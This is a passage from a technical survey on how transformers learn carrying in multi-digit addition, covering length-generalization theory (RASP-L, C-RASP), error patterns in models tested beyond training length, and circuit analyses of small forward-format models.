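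That success does not show that the models learned full lookahead. The sampling procedure builds chains that contain a carry, so a long run of pairs that sum to 9 almost always has a generating pair below it. A model that looks only at a limited window and defaults to "carry" would therefore both fit the balanced data and pass the hard-carry test. The test chains were also not much longer than the longest ones in training, with a difference of five positions for a training limit such as 45 digits.

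The conjecture correctly predicts that the reversed format generalizes more easily, since its program is shorter. It less clearly predicts the forward format's failure. RASP-L can express addition in both formats, so the failure has to come from a lack of diversity in the training data, meaning that some shorter program also fits random sums. The paper doesn't give such a program. If each place in a window takes at least one statement, a program that looks at a window of nine places is not obviously shorter than the ten-statement program. One with a window of five might be, and it would get only about one digit in 200,000 wrong, which might be accurate enough to count as near-optimal training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how diverse the data must be.

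### The translation-invariance argument

Xu and colleagues take a different approach and ask what the training sums determine about each answer digit. They start with absolute position encodings. If a model trains only on $n$-digit sums, the answer digit at place $n+1$ is always 0 or 1, and all higher places are empty. The model has no reason to use operand digits above place $n$, so it learns to compute

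$$(a \bmod 10^n) + (b \bmod 10^n).$$

Learnability theory predicts that a model trained on four-digit sums will answer 91234 + 15678 with 6912, which is 1234 + 5678. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained on 100,000 four- or five-digit sums.

With relative encodings, they argue, the model is translation-invariant, meaning that it applies the same rule at every place. Counting places from the units, they write the probability of answer digit $c_i$ as

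$$P(c_i \mid a_{\le i}, b_{\le i}) = P(c_i \mid a_{i-n+1},\dots,a_i,\; b_{i-n+1},\dots,b_i).$$

The left side depends on all the operand digits up to place $i$, and the right side on only the last $n$ pairs. The two can differ only when the $n-1$ pairs below place $i$ all sum to 9, the rare case noted earlier. Otherwise, the model can treat each part of a long sum as a short sum it can already do.

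The equation assumes that the rule is the same at every place (translation invariance) and that it uses at most $n$ digit pairs. The second assumption does not follow from the first. Full lookahead is also invariant, but it can use a pair at any distance. The reversed-format lookup is invariant too, and it isn't a window of operand digits. The proof therefore assumes a window and calculates how rarely it would fail.

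The window is also one digit pair too narrow. In 555 + 445 = 1000, the leading 1 depends on all three digit pairs, so a model that gets every three-digit sum right from the operands alone must use three lower pairs, but the equation includes only two. With that correction, the argument describes a model that handles every carry chain of up to $n$ positions and may fail on longer ones. The training sums can't determine the rule beyond that length, so what the model does with longer chains depends on which kinds of rule training tends to produce. The RASP-L conjecture is an attempt to predict this.

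Training in practice may not produce a window that wide. Xu and colleagues assume unlimited training on $n$-digit sums, which includes every possible carry chain. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained on random sums of up to about 45 digits, but these probably contained no carry chains longer than nine positions, so the data did not require a window of 45.

For evidence on relative encodings, Xu and colleagues cite other groups' results, including models that trained on five-digit sums and then added 20-digit numbers. If the 20-digit test sums were random, a strict window of four would get about 99.9% of them right. Success on such a test would therefore fit the theorem and an exact carry rule equally well.

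### C-RASP and a provable guarantee

The RASP-L conjecture is an empirical generalization, and RASP-L is only partly formal, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with a stricter language, C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". An extended version also allows two kinds of positional information. Local relations pick out tokens a fixed short distance away, such as the previous token, and periodic relations depend on a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions.

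A C-RASP program can compute the carry out of the most significant digit pair by counting, if each pair is already a single symbol and the most significant pair comes first. Let the symbol be g if the pair generates a carry, s if it stops one and p if it passes one on. The carry out is 1 when the first symbol other than p is a g. The program keeps a running count of the symbols that aren't p, marks any g where the count is exactly 1, and checks whether there is a mark.

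If the least significant pair comes first, the carry depends on the last symbol other than p. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can recognize this pattern, which they write with different letters, even with local and periodic relations. Transformers they trained on strings of up to 50 symbols from this language failed to generalize to strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

This result is consistent with the two-layer construction for the flip-flop task, which finds the last write instruction at any distance. That construction gives recent tokens a bonus that depends on their distance, however long the input is, whereas a local relation in C-RASP can't reach beyond a fixed distance. Local relations can still express any bounded window, which only has to check a fixed number of recent symbols. When the pairs arrive from the units up, extended C-RASP can therefore express a window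 of any chosen width but not the exact rule. A model that writes its answer in reverse can avoid the problem, because each answer digit records the state of the carry.

The guarantee applies to an idealized learner. For each context length $n$, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens and whose complexity penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible among such transformers. The penalty covers layers, heads, numerical precision, weight size, and attention between distant positions based only on position. Huang and colleagues proved that if extended C-RASP can express the task, there is some length $N_0$ beyond which every transformer the learner picks is correct on its whole context.

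The proof works by elimination. Because the penalty stays bounded, the learner can only choose among finitely many algorithms. Each incorrect one makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

This learner sees every input up to its training length, including the hardest carry chains. A model trained on random sums doesn't, which may be why forward models failed after random training even though at least the carry out of the top digit has a short counting program. Balanced sampling comes closer to full coverage. The comparison isn't exact, because a real model also has to match up the digits of the two operands before it can classify the pairs.

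### Is addition inside C-RASP?

Huang and colleagues proved that addition without hints is outside extended C-RASP. Their proof splits the input between two people, Alice and Bob. If a C-RASP program could do the task, Alice could summarize her half of an input of length $2N$ in about $\log N$ bits, and Bob could work out everything that follows. But adding 0 to a number means copying it, and an arbitrary $N$-digit binary number takes $N$ bits to describe, so the summary is too short for large $N$.

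The proof uses sums of the form $x + 0$, which have no carries. It holds for either order of the answer digits, since a reversed copy contains just as much information. Addition without hints is therefore outside the class in both formats, because of the difficulty of fetching digits rather than carrying. The result agrees with Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' finding that models without hints failed on longer sums. It applies to models with absolute position encodings or none.

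With hints, the theorem no longer applies directly, because C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet and every additional digit place needs another hint symbol. A later language, C\*-RASP, allows unlimited symbols and lets programs test whether two of them match. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) used it to study models that write out intermediate steps. They give each storage location a unique "signpost" token. They describe these tokens as generalizing index hints, and see their result as a theoretical explanation of why hints help.

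Kraus and colleagues proved that, with signposts and a suitable way of recording the steps, an idealized transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalize to longer runs. Since a Turing machine can add, the result covers addition in principle. But the transformer must write a long record of the machine's steps, while the addition models considered so far write only hints and answer digits.

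| Format | Position relative to the C-RASP family |
|---|---|
| No hints, forward or reversed answer | Outside extended C-RASP, by Huang and colleagues' copying argument |
| Index hints, reversed answer | Probably inside C\*-RASP, but neither paper proves it |
| Index hints, forward answer | Not settled by either paper |
| Signposts and a full record of the steps | Inside C\*-RASP, by Kraus and colleagues' general result |

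The entry for reversed answers with hints is an inference. The program would need to match the current and previous hints, read the digits beside them and apply a finite table, and C\*-RASP seems to allow each step. In forward format, the carry into a middle place depends on the first pair of digits to its right that doesn't sum to 9. The counting program above handles only the carry out of the top place, and extending it to middle places would mean comparing counts taken at different places.

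### How long the training sums must be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee gives no value for $N_0$, so a task could be inside C-RASP and still need training inputs too long to be practical. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for explicit bounds on the training length needed, given the complexity of the correct program. Their learner tries candidate programs from simplest to most complex and returns the first one that agrees with every training string up to that length.

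Strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough to identify a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, where $c$ is that number. Carrying needs only two states, so strings of two digit pairs would be enough. These strings show what each class of pair does from each state, which determines the rule. A learner that preferred small automata would therefore learn to carry from very short sums. Transformers seem to need much more because a rule that is simple for an automaton is not necessarily simple for them.

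For a class of one-layer C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues proved that a training length of order $T^2$ is sufficient, where $T$ measures the precision of the program's numbers. For a two-layer class with $K$ heads, the bound is $T^{O(K)}$. They found no bound for C-RASP as a whole, and Yang, Bergsträßer and others showed in 2026 that no algorithm can compute one. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and gives better bounds for two restricted versions of the language, one of which matches transformers with fixed precision.

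For these versions, the previous upper bound on the number of training strings needed was doubly exponential in the size of the correct program. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced it to a single exponential. They proved that any two programs that disagree do so on some string with a short compressed description, in which a repeated block is written once with a repeat count. A hard-carry sum has this form, with one generating pair followed by a long run of pairs that sum to 9. Balanced sampling adds many strings of this kind, so its success with forward models fits the theorem, although the theorem is about an ideal learner.

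The same paper discusses the task of recognizing strings that have an even number of a's and at most $k$ a's in total. C-RASP can express this task for every $k$, yet trained transformers fail to generalize even at $k = 50$. The known program grows polynomially with $k$, so the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially. Checking whether a string has more than $k$ a's needs a program whose size grows only with $\log k$, and models generalize much better on that task. A proof that hinted addition belongs to C\*-RASP would therefore not show that an ordinary training run would find the exact rule.

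### From the task to a particular model

These theories make the same prediction for every run with the same task, format and training data, so they can't predict which of those runs will succeed. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did 20 such runs per setting, and not every reversed model passed the hard-carry test, even with training sums longer than 40 digits. The formal results also assume an exhaustive search or an explicit complexity penalty instead of ordinary gradient training, so their guarantees don't directly apply to any trained network.

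Even a correct prediction doesn't show which method a model uses. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues examined the method on a simpler task, counting from one number to another. They replaced the models' earlier outputs with random numbers and checked whether the models still followed the steps of the RASP-L program. The models nearly always added one to the previous number, even on sequences longer than those in training. But models trained on short sequences had learned the stopping step only approximately. They didn't reliably stop at the right number, and some stopped too early.

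The paper doesn't report a similar test for addition. The equivalent for a reversed model would be the overwriting test described earlier. A model could pass that test and still fail on long sums because it fetches the wrong digits or stops too soon.

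## Error patterns in models tested beyond their training length

When a model gets a long sum wrong, the incorrect digits can show whether it lost a carry or added the wrong pair of digits. The clearest record of lost carries comes from the Neural GPU, which predates the transformer.

### The Neural GPU's carry limits

The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, applies the same convolutional layers once for each input symbol. Longer sums therefore get more steps, which should always be enough to move a carry from the units to the top digit.

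Most of the 1,121 decimal models that Price and colleagues trained failed once carries reached 7 to 9 digits, although such models did almost perfectly on random sums. Another 5.5% could carry across at least 33 digits, and about 1% reached 52. Almost none had limits between 9 and 33 digits.

The gap between the clusters suggests that training settled on one of two kinds of solution instead of improving a single one by degrees. Even the better kind had a limit. Price and colleagues roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million training runs to find a model that could carry across 1,000 digits. (The percentages they report fit a few million better, but that is hardly more practical.)

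A comparison with binary addition helps to explain the lower limit. Binary models typically failed on carries longer than about 20 positions, while most decimal models became unreliable after 6. Half of all random binary digit pairs pass a carry on, so a carry travels 20 positions with a probability of roughly $2^{-20}$. Only one decimal pair in ten passes a carry on, so the probability for six positions is about $10^{-6}$. Both are about one in a million. The limit therefore follows the rarity of long carries in random training data, as one would expect from an approximation fitted to those data. If it came from how far the network can move information, it should be a similar number of positions in both bases.

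### A collapse between 15 and 20 digits

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sums of up to five digits and tested them on sums of up to 20. The models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and they produced all the answer digits in one pass. They therefore had no earlier answer digits to use and had to compute every carry from the operands.

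One configuration with relative position encodings averaged 99.9% accuracy on 10-digit sums, 98.3% on 15-digit sums and only 18.2% on 20-digit sums. Jelassi and colleagues analyzed the errors of a model that got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, two of them consecutive. Beyond that, more carries or longer runs of them made no difference. Most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, usually in the two leading places.

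The first of these findings is weaker evidence than it seems. About 98.5% of random 20-digit sums contain two consecutive carries, and only about one in 1,500 has fewer than three carries. Nearly all the failures would therefore fall on sums with these carry patterns even if carries had no effect on accuracy. A random sample of 10,000 sums would include only about seven with fewer than three carries, too few for a reliable comparison.

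The plateau is more informative. Consecutive carries don't always form a carry chain, because each pair of digits may generate its own carry. In 777 + 888, for example, all three positions produce a carry, but none depends on the one below. In a random run of carries, each carry after the first has about an 18% chance of coming from a pair that sums to 9. A model with a window of one would get the next digit wrong whenever that happened. It would get through a run of two carries 82% of the time, but a run of six only 37% of the time. Its accuracy should therefore keep falling as the runs get longer, and Jelassi and colleagues saw no such fall.

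A wider window would be hard to detect in this way, but it would also cause far fewer errors than observed. Based on the error rates derived earlier, a model with a window of two should get about 92% of random 20-digit sums right. No fixed window can explain a drop in accuracy from 98% to 18% between 15 and 20 digits, because the number of long chains grows only in proportion to the length of the sum.

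Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the models have trouble finding the right digits. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to give only the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000. This remainder depends on the last three digit pairs, so at most two carries matter, however long the operands are. With relative encodings, the models scored 100% at 15 digits but 15.2% or 9.8% at 20, depending on the encoding. Accuracy fell about as much as in ordinary addition, although long carry chains could not have caused the drop.

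They also tested addition without carries, in which each answer digit is the sum of the two digits in that position, modulo 10. Models with relative position encodings extrapolated to longer numbers on this task, but models with absolute encodings usually got only the five leftmost digits right, the positions they had seen in training. Since the absolute models fail even without carries, their failure on longer sums is not evidence about how they carry.

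### Isolated errors in the reversed format

Zhou, Alon and colleagues achieved the longest extrapolation described so far in a standard transformer, using models trained on sums of up to 40 digits with reversed answers and index hints. At 100 digits, they found about as many errors with a carry as without. The errors were spread over all positions, and more than 90% were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers. They concluded that carrying was not a major obstacle.

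Errors split evenly between positions with and without an incoming carry, which counts against one kind of carry error. A model that uses only a bounded window of digits and defaults to "no carry" would make all its mistakes at positions that receive a carry. But about half the positions in a random sum receive one, so a model that guessed at random whenever the previous pair of digits summed to 9 would produce an even split, and all its mistakes would be carry errors. Sorting the errors by the sum of the previous pair would separate this kind of guessing from errors unrelated to carrying. If carrying is not the cause, only about a tenth of the errors should follow a pair that sums to 9.

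If a wrong digit takes a random value, the single-digit errors fit the longer form of the lookup rule given earlier better than the shorter form. Such a digit would cause a second error about 6% of the time under the longer form, which uses the written digit only when its pair sums to 9, and about a third of the time under the shorter form, which always compares the written digit with the pair sum. If the errors are lost carries, they can't be used to distinguish the two forms, because a digit that is off by one carry would cause a second error about one time in ten under either.

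Based on the exact-match figures given earlier, the best run's score at 100 digits rules out a window of up to three digit pairs, but not a wider one. The 1,000 test sums contained about 5,000 positions where the previous pair summed to 9 and received a carry. To achieve that score, the model must have handled almost all of them correctly. But at nine in ten of those positions, looking one pair further back would have been enough to determine the carry, so they are weak evidence for the lookup.

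Other findings in the paper suggest that reversing the answer makes digit finding the main difficulty. Zhou, Alon and colleagues varied the longest sum in training and measured how far their models extrapolated:

| Longest training sums | Longest sums with good accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

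Short sums already contain every case of the reversed carry rule, so the improvement probably comes from training on finding digits over a wider range of distances and hint sequences.

The errors of models without hints are also consistent with this. When models trained on 10 digits tried 11, they often summed digits next to the correct ones. When the researchers wrote the two digits of each pair side by side, so that the model no longer had to match the operands, the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer. Models with hints but with position encodings other than FIRE often stopped before the end of the answer.

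In forward format, the best models lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues suggest that carry propagation became too difficult for the models. Random test sums give only limited support for this explanation. Going from 60 to 100 digits raises the number of long carry chains by about two-thirds, so a model that failed only on long chains would make about two-thirds more errors. A steeper decline would need another cause, such as attention becoming less reliable over longer distances.

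### Different seeds, different extrapolation

Accuracy at the training lengths doesn't predict how well a model will add longer numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and added perfectly at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. In a second experiment with three sets of initial weights and five data orders, some initial weights gave good results in almost any order, while results from others depended heavily on the order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on short sums stayed the same.

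It is hard to tell from ten runs whether the results form a continuous range. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train models on reversed addition with hints, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them at 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a cluster that extrapolated well and a cluster that did not. The clusters also appeared under a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single token, so all-or-nothing exact-match scoring did not create them. One-layer models never extrapolated, however wide they were, despite being perfect at the training lengths. Successful runs appeared once the models had three layers.

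These clusters resemble those of the Neural GPU, but they probably have a different cause. The failing models could presumably add random 35-digit sums, and random 40-digit sums contain almost the same mix of carry chains. So the five extra digits are much more likely to disrupt how the models find digits than how they carry.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that models trained only on reversed addition failed beyond their training length. Models also trained on related tasks, including addition without carries and marking where carries occur, extrapolated further. Addition without carries gives practice at finding digits but none at carrying. Here too, results differed noticeably between seeds.

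Because of this variation, findings from a detailed study of one successful model may not apply to a model from another run of the same training program, which may have learned something else.

### Models that train on their own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) increased the length of the numbers a standard transformer could add by training it in rounds. The model first learned from correctly labelled short sums. In each later round, it answered 50,000 sums one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. The model had about 14 million parameters and used neither a position encoding nor index hints.

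In reversed format, a model that started with sums of up to 16 digits became nearly perfect on 100-digit sums. In forward format, a model that started with sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. The forward model needed a filter that discarded answers much shorter than the others in the same batch, because errors otherwise built up from round to round.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran a controlled test of carrying. They gave 20-digit sums to models that had started at 10 digits and trained on their own answers up to 19. They grouped the sums by the length of the longest carry cascade, with at least 500 sums for each length. The reversed model was almost perfect at every cascade length, while the forward model's accuracy fell to 80% when the carry crossed all 20 positions.

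An accuracy of 80% is still surprisingly high for the forward model. The longest carry chain it had seen was probably seven or eight positions, given the amount of random data it trained on, so a window fitted to that data should have failed on much shorter cascades unless it defaulted to "carry". The forward models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also trained on random sums, and they failed their hard-carry test completely. The self-trained model may have learned to search for the deciding pair, or it may have learned to default to "carry". The test sorted sums by their carries, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

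The reversed models made two main kinds of mistakes. Some answers left out digits, mostly near the end, where the most significant digits come in this format. Others had a wrong digit, usually off by one, so many of these errors probably came from a wrong carry.

A model can get a carry wrong even if it has learned the right carry rule. It has to fetch the previous digit pair to work out the carry, and if it fetches the neighbouring pair instead, it applies the rule to the wrong digits and the answer digit can be off by one. The reversed model handled cascades of every length and the mistakes clustered near the end of the answer, so unreliable fetching seems a more likely cause than a limit on cascade length.

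Training a model on its own answers could also preserve systematic errors. When Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues corrupted some of the training data, answers with dropped digits or digits changed by one did more damage than random answers. Accuracy on sums that the model had answered wrongly fell further in later rounds, so the training reinforced those mistakes. The model could still learn to add longer numbers, as long as there weren't too many wrong answers in the training data.

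### When the model can choose the order of the digits

Most comparisons of forward and reversed formats use separately trained models. *The Confidence Shortcut* compares the two orders in a single masked diffusion model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones, so it can write the answer digits in any order. It usually starts with the digit it is most confident about.

Kim and No, who wrote the paper, trained a small two-layer model on 20,000 sums of two 32-digit numbers. They then tested it on sums of the same length with longer carry chains, which separates the effect of chain length from the effect of operand length. They also tried two training methods, PUMA and PAPL, that put more emphasis on the digits the model finds easy. On sums with at least 28 consecutive pairs that sum to 9, exact match was:

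| Training | Most confident digit first | Units first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random masking | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL, with mild weighting | 2.6% | 3.0% |

Models trained with the standard method or PUMA solved every test sum when they started with the units digit. They made errors only when they could write a higher digit before the lower digits that would have shown whether to carry into it.

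The errors are the clearest example so far of what a bounded window would produce. Among chains that ended below the top digit, every observed failure of these two models was an off-by-one digit at the first position above the run of 9s. If the two digits added there generated a carry, the model's output was as if a carry had also come in, and if they stopped a carry, as if none had. For example, the model wrote 6 for 5 + 1 when an incoming carry made the correct digit 7, and 5 for 9 + 5 when no carry came in and the correct digit was 4.

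In the PUMA model, 751 such digits came before any digit in the chain below, and all 751 followed this rule. The model got the digit right in all 441 cases where the guess was right, and wrong in all 310 where the guess was wrong.

This default is different from always assuming "carry" or "no carry". The model would pass every time if a test used only chains that begin and end with generating pairs, so a better test would combine both kinds of pair at each end of the chain.

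LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, made similar mistakes. On 200 sums with chains of length 28, it failed on 8.5% when it began with the digits it was most confident about and on none when it began with the units.

Too little training data can also make errors increase with the length of the carry chain. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) reports this in transformers that computed $3n+1$ for odd numbers. In bases 8 and 16, models with slightly too few training examples became less accurate as the longest run of digits that could pass on a carry grew. With enough examples, the models reached full accuracy on new numbers from the same range. The test inputs were no longer than those in training, so the result supports the link between rare chains and errors, but not a claim about longer sums.

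### Three-digit sums after exhaustive two-digit training

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums. These sums cover all 200 cases of the schoolbook rule, so cases missing from training could not explain a failure on longer sums. The models wrote their answers in forward format, with zeros to keep the number of digits fixed, as in 49+07=056. They still failed on three-digit sums, and Shintani traced the failure through several stages.

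A change in layout alone can cause errors. A one-layer model with learned absolute positions got 92% of two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The values and carries hadn't changed, so the model must have been unable to find the digits in their new places. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44%, but accuracy on the original fell to 59%.

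The second stage involved the hundreds digit. In two-digit addition, this digit is always 0 or 1 and shows only whether a carry came from the tens. The model continued to treat it that way in three-digit sums, as Xu and colleagues' argument about absolute positions would predict. Shintani found that the model's raw score for the digit that would only mark a carry was 99 to 288 points higher than its score for the true hundreds digit, depending on the test. Additional training on familiar sums didn't change this, but after training on examples aimed at the error, the true digit scored 30 to 110 points higher.

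That repair raised exact match on three-digit sums only to between 2.5% and 4.5%. The models now often wrote the upper digits correctly but followed them with the wrong lower digits. In the third stage, Shintani therefore added training examples that taught different parts of the answer:

| Extra training examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
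| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits combined with correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

The last row suggests that the models had trouble combining the two parts of the answer. A larger model with two layers showed the same ranking and reached 72% to 75% with the combined examples. When this model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error in 95% to 97% of cases.

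Shintani describes the remaining errors in the tens digit as depending on the carry. The wrong digit was on average about 2.1 too low when the tens column produced no carry, and 1.3 too high when it did. But random mistakes would produce nearly the same pattern, so the signs alone are weak evidence of a problem with carries. The correct tens digit averages about 6 without a carry out of the column and about 3 with one, so a random wrong digit would be about 1.8 too low without a carry and 1.8 too high with one. However, training aimed at these errors raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66% to 82%.

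These experiments show that a model can see every case of the carry rule and still not apply it at a new digit position. They reveal little about long carry chains, since three-digit sums have none. The models were also extremely small, and by the later stages they had trained on examples chosen to fix earlier failures, so those stages don't measure extrapolation from two-digit sums alone.

### More carries than in training

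In *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition* (ICML 2026 workshop), Jeong and Park varied the number of carries rather than the length of the numbers. They trained one-layer transformers on six-digit sums with few carries and tested them on six-digit sums with more than two. They compared masked diffusion models with autoregressive models, which generate tokens one at a time in a fixed order.

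The diffusion models did better than the autoregressive models on sums with many carries, but resampling the training data largely closed the gap. This suggests that the autoregressive models could represent the necessary computation and that the mix of training examples limited their accuracy. In both kinds of model, attention gathered the information needed to add the digits, and the feed-forward layer made the answer easier to read with a linear probe. Jeong and Park attribute the difference between the models to how clearly the internal states after attention separate positions with a carry from those without. When they froze the earlier part of each network and retrained only the feed-forward layer, the ranking of the models stayed the same.

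The split tests whether a model can handle more carries, not longer carry chains. Three carries in a six-digit sum may all come from separate generating pairs, and a model with a window of one could get them right. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses a similar test called "hard carry", which requires the largest possible carry in every column, as in 999 + 999, where every pair generates its own. Models that wrote reversed answers to three-digit sums remained generally accurate on it, but did worse with three or four operands than with two. For two operands, that accuracy shows that the models can handle many carries at once, but not that they can pass one carry along a chain.

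### Error signatures by format

Models lose carries at the top of long carry chains mainly when they have to write a digit before the lower-place digits. When they write the units first, the errors reported so far look more like failures to find digits or to track the answer's length.

| How the model writes the answer | Errors observed | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| All digits together, Neural GPU (Price and colleagues) | Sharp failure beyond a certain carry length | Bounded window |
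| All digits together, transformer encoder (Jelassi and colleagues) | A few wrong digits, mostly in the leading places, with no further effect of longer runs of carries | Digit finding |
| Forward, without hints (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues) | 80% accuracy when a carry crosses all 20 positions | Imperfect lookahead, or a window with a favorable default |
| Forward, very small models (Shintani) | Failure in a new layout, then a hundreds digit that only marks a carry | Digit finding and position-specific rules |
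| Reversed, with hints (Zhou, Alon and colleagues) | Isolated wrong digits at any position, equally common with and without carries | Unreliable execution |
| Reversed, without hints (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues) | Missing digits and digits off by one, mostly near the end | Digit finding, including the digits needed for the carry |
| Most confident digit first (*The Confidence Shortcut*) | Digits off by one just above a long run of 9s | Bounded window |
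| Units first, same models with standard or PUMA training | None on the chains tested | |

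## Circuits found in models trained and tested at one length

The most detailed accounts of how transformers carry come from studies of small models that write the answer in forward format. Researchers trained and tested each model at only one digit count.

### A one-layer model that looks two places down

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. They padded shorter numbers with zeros, so every sum was 18 tokens long. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, far too few for the model to have memorized the answers.

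Averaging out the model's internal state at one token after another showed where the computation happens. Doing this at tokens before the equals sign made almost no difference. The computation took place at six tokens, from the equals sign to the tens digit of the answer, and each mainly affected the digit the model was about to write.

For a middle digit such as the thousands, the three heads read three neighbouring digit pairs. One adds the thousands pair and drops any carry. Another detects whether the hundreds pair generates a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The third detects only whether the tens pair generates a carry. According to Quirke and Barez, the feed-forward layer then looks up the answer digit among 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, though they did not test that step experimentally. On sums without carries, averaging out the head that adds the current pair raised the model's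 loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while averaging out either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

This procedure is a bounded-window approximation with a window of two and a default of "no carry". In 25743 + 14259 = 40002, the units generate a carry, and the tens, hundreds and thousands pairs each sum to 9. The carry should reach the ten-thousands, but with a window of two it reaches only the hundreds, and the procedure gives 39002.

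The failure rate fits this description. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, report that a one-layer model of the same design failed on 12,621 sums per million. On random five-digit sums, a model with a strict window of two would fail on 13,500 per million, and one with a window of one on about 174,000. If the test sums were random, the actual model did slightly better than a strict window of two would allow, so it may have handled a few of the longer chains. The answer 0901 for 555 + 446, quoted earlier from the same group, doesn't fit as well, because a window of two would give 0001. The width of the window may have varied between training runs.

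Quirke and Barez also trained separate models on 10-digit and 15-digit sums, but the heads still covered only three digit pairs at a time. More heads didn't help either. In a model with four heads, two read the same pairs, and Quirke and colleagues found that one-layer models with four or five heads had no lower loss. Adding more cascading sums to the training data made training faster but did not change the final loss. The smallest change that worked was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer.

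These models were therefore limited by their depth. The six-layer forward models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues were deep enough, but they still failed on long carry chains until balanced carry sampling added such chains to the training data.

### The sub-tasks of an exact rule

Quirke and colleagues set out to explain how models with two or three layers get past this limit. Their paper has gone through several versions, one of them titled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, and the 2026 version covers 46 models. It splits addition into sub-tasks, each with a short name:

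- SA, or base add, is the sum of a digit pair modulo 10.
- ST, or sum type, is the pair's label: 1, 0 or, for a sum of 9, U.
- SV is the resolved carry out of a position, after every lower pair has had its effect.

TriAdd, the combining rule described earlier, keeps the higher pair's label unless that label is U. Applied from the units up, it turns ST into SV:

$$SV_i=\mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_i,\,SV_{i-1}).$$

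At the units, $SV_0$ equals $ST_0$, with U counted as 0 because nothing can carry into the units. The answer digit at position $i$ is $(SA_i+SV_{i-1}) \bmod 10$. For 25743 + 14259, this gives:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 7, 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 9 |
| SA | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ST | 0 | U | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
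| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer digit, window of two | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The SV of the ten-thousands is 0, so the leading digit of the six-digit answer is 0.

The table fills in SV from the units up, but the model reads the digits from the top down. After reading the first two digits of 14259, the model can already compute that the thousands pair sums to 9, so the carry into the ten-thousands is U. The carry stays U through the next two pairs, and the final 9 makes it 1. The 2026 version describes the algorithm as a left-to-right process that gradually removes uncertainty about the carries.

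An equation in the 2025 version defines TriAdd to return "no carry" instead of U when both pairs sum to 9. This gives the right answer if the combining starts at the units, but a model that combined the thousands and hundreds first would lose a carry that arrives later. A model that combines pairs in the order it reads them therefore has to keep U.

### The rule in one five-digit model

Quirke and colleagues mapped the sub-tasks onto nodes, where a node is one attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. A five-digit model with two layers used 36 nodes, and a one-layer model used 21. In their reconstruction, the two-layer model starts computing before the equals sign. It classifies the hundreds pair at the hundreds digit of the second number, and the tens pair one token later. At the units digit it combines the tens and units, and at the equals sign it combines the rest, which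 gives the leading digit of the answer.

They reached this account after two earlier hypotheses had failed. A Python version of it added a million pairs of numbers without an error, which confirms the rule's arithmetic but doesn't show whether the network uses the rule. Their evidence about the network came from ablation, activation patching and a statistical summary of each head's outputs, which fell into three clusters where the account predicted an ST value.

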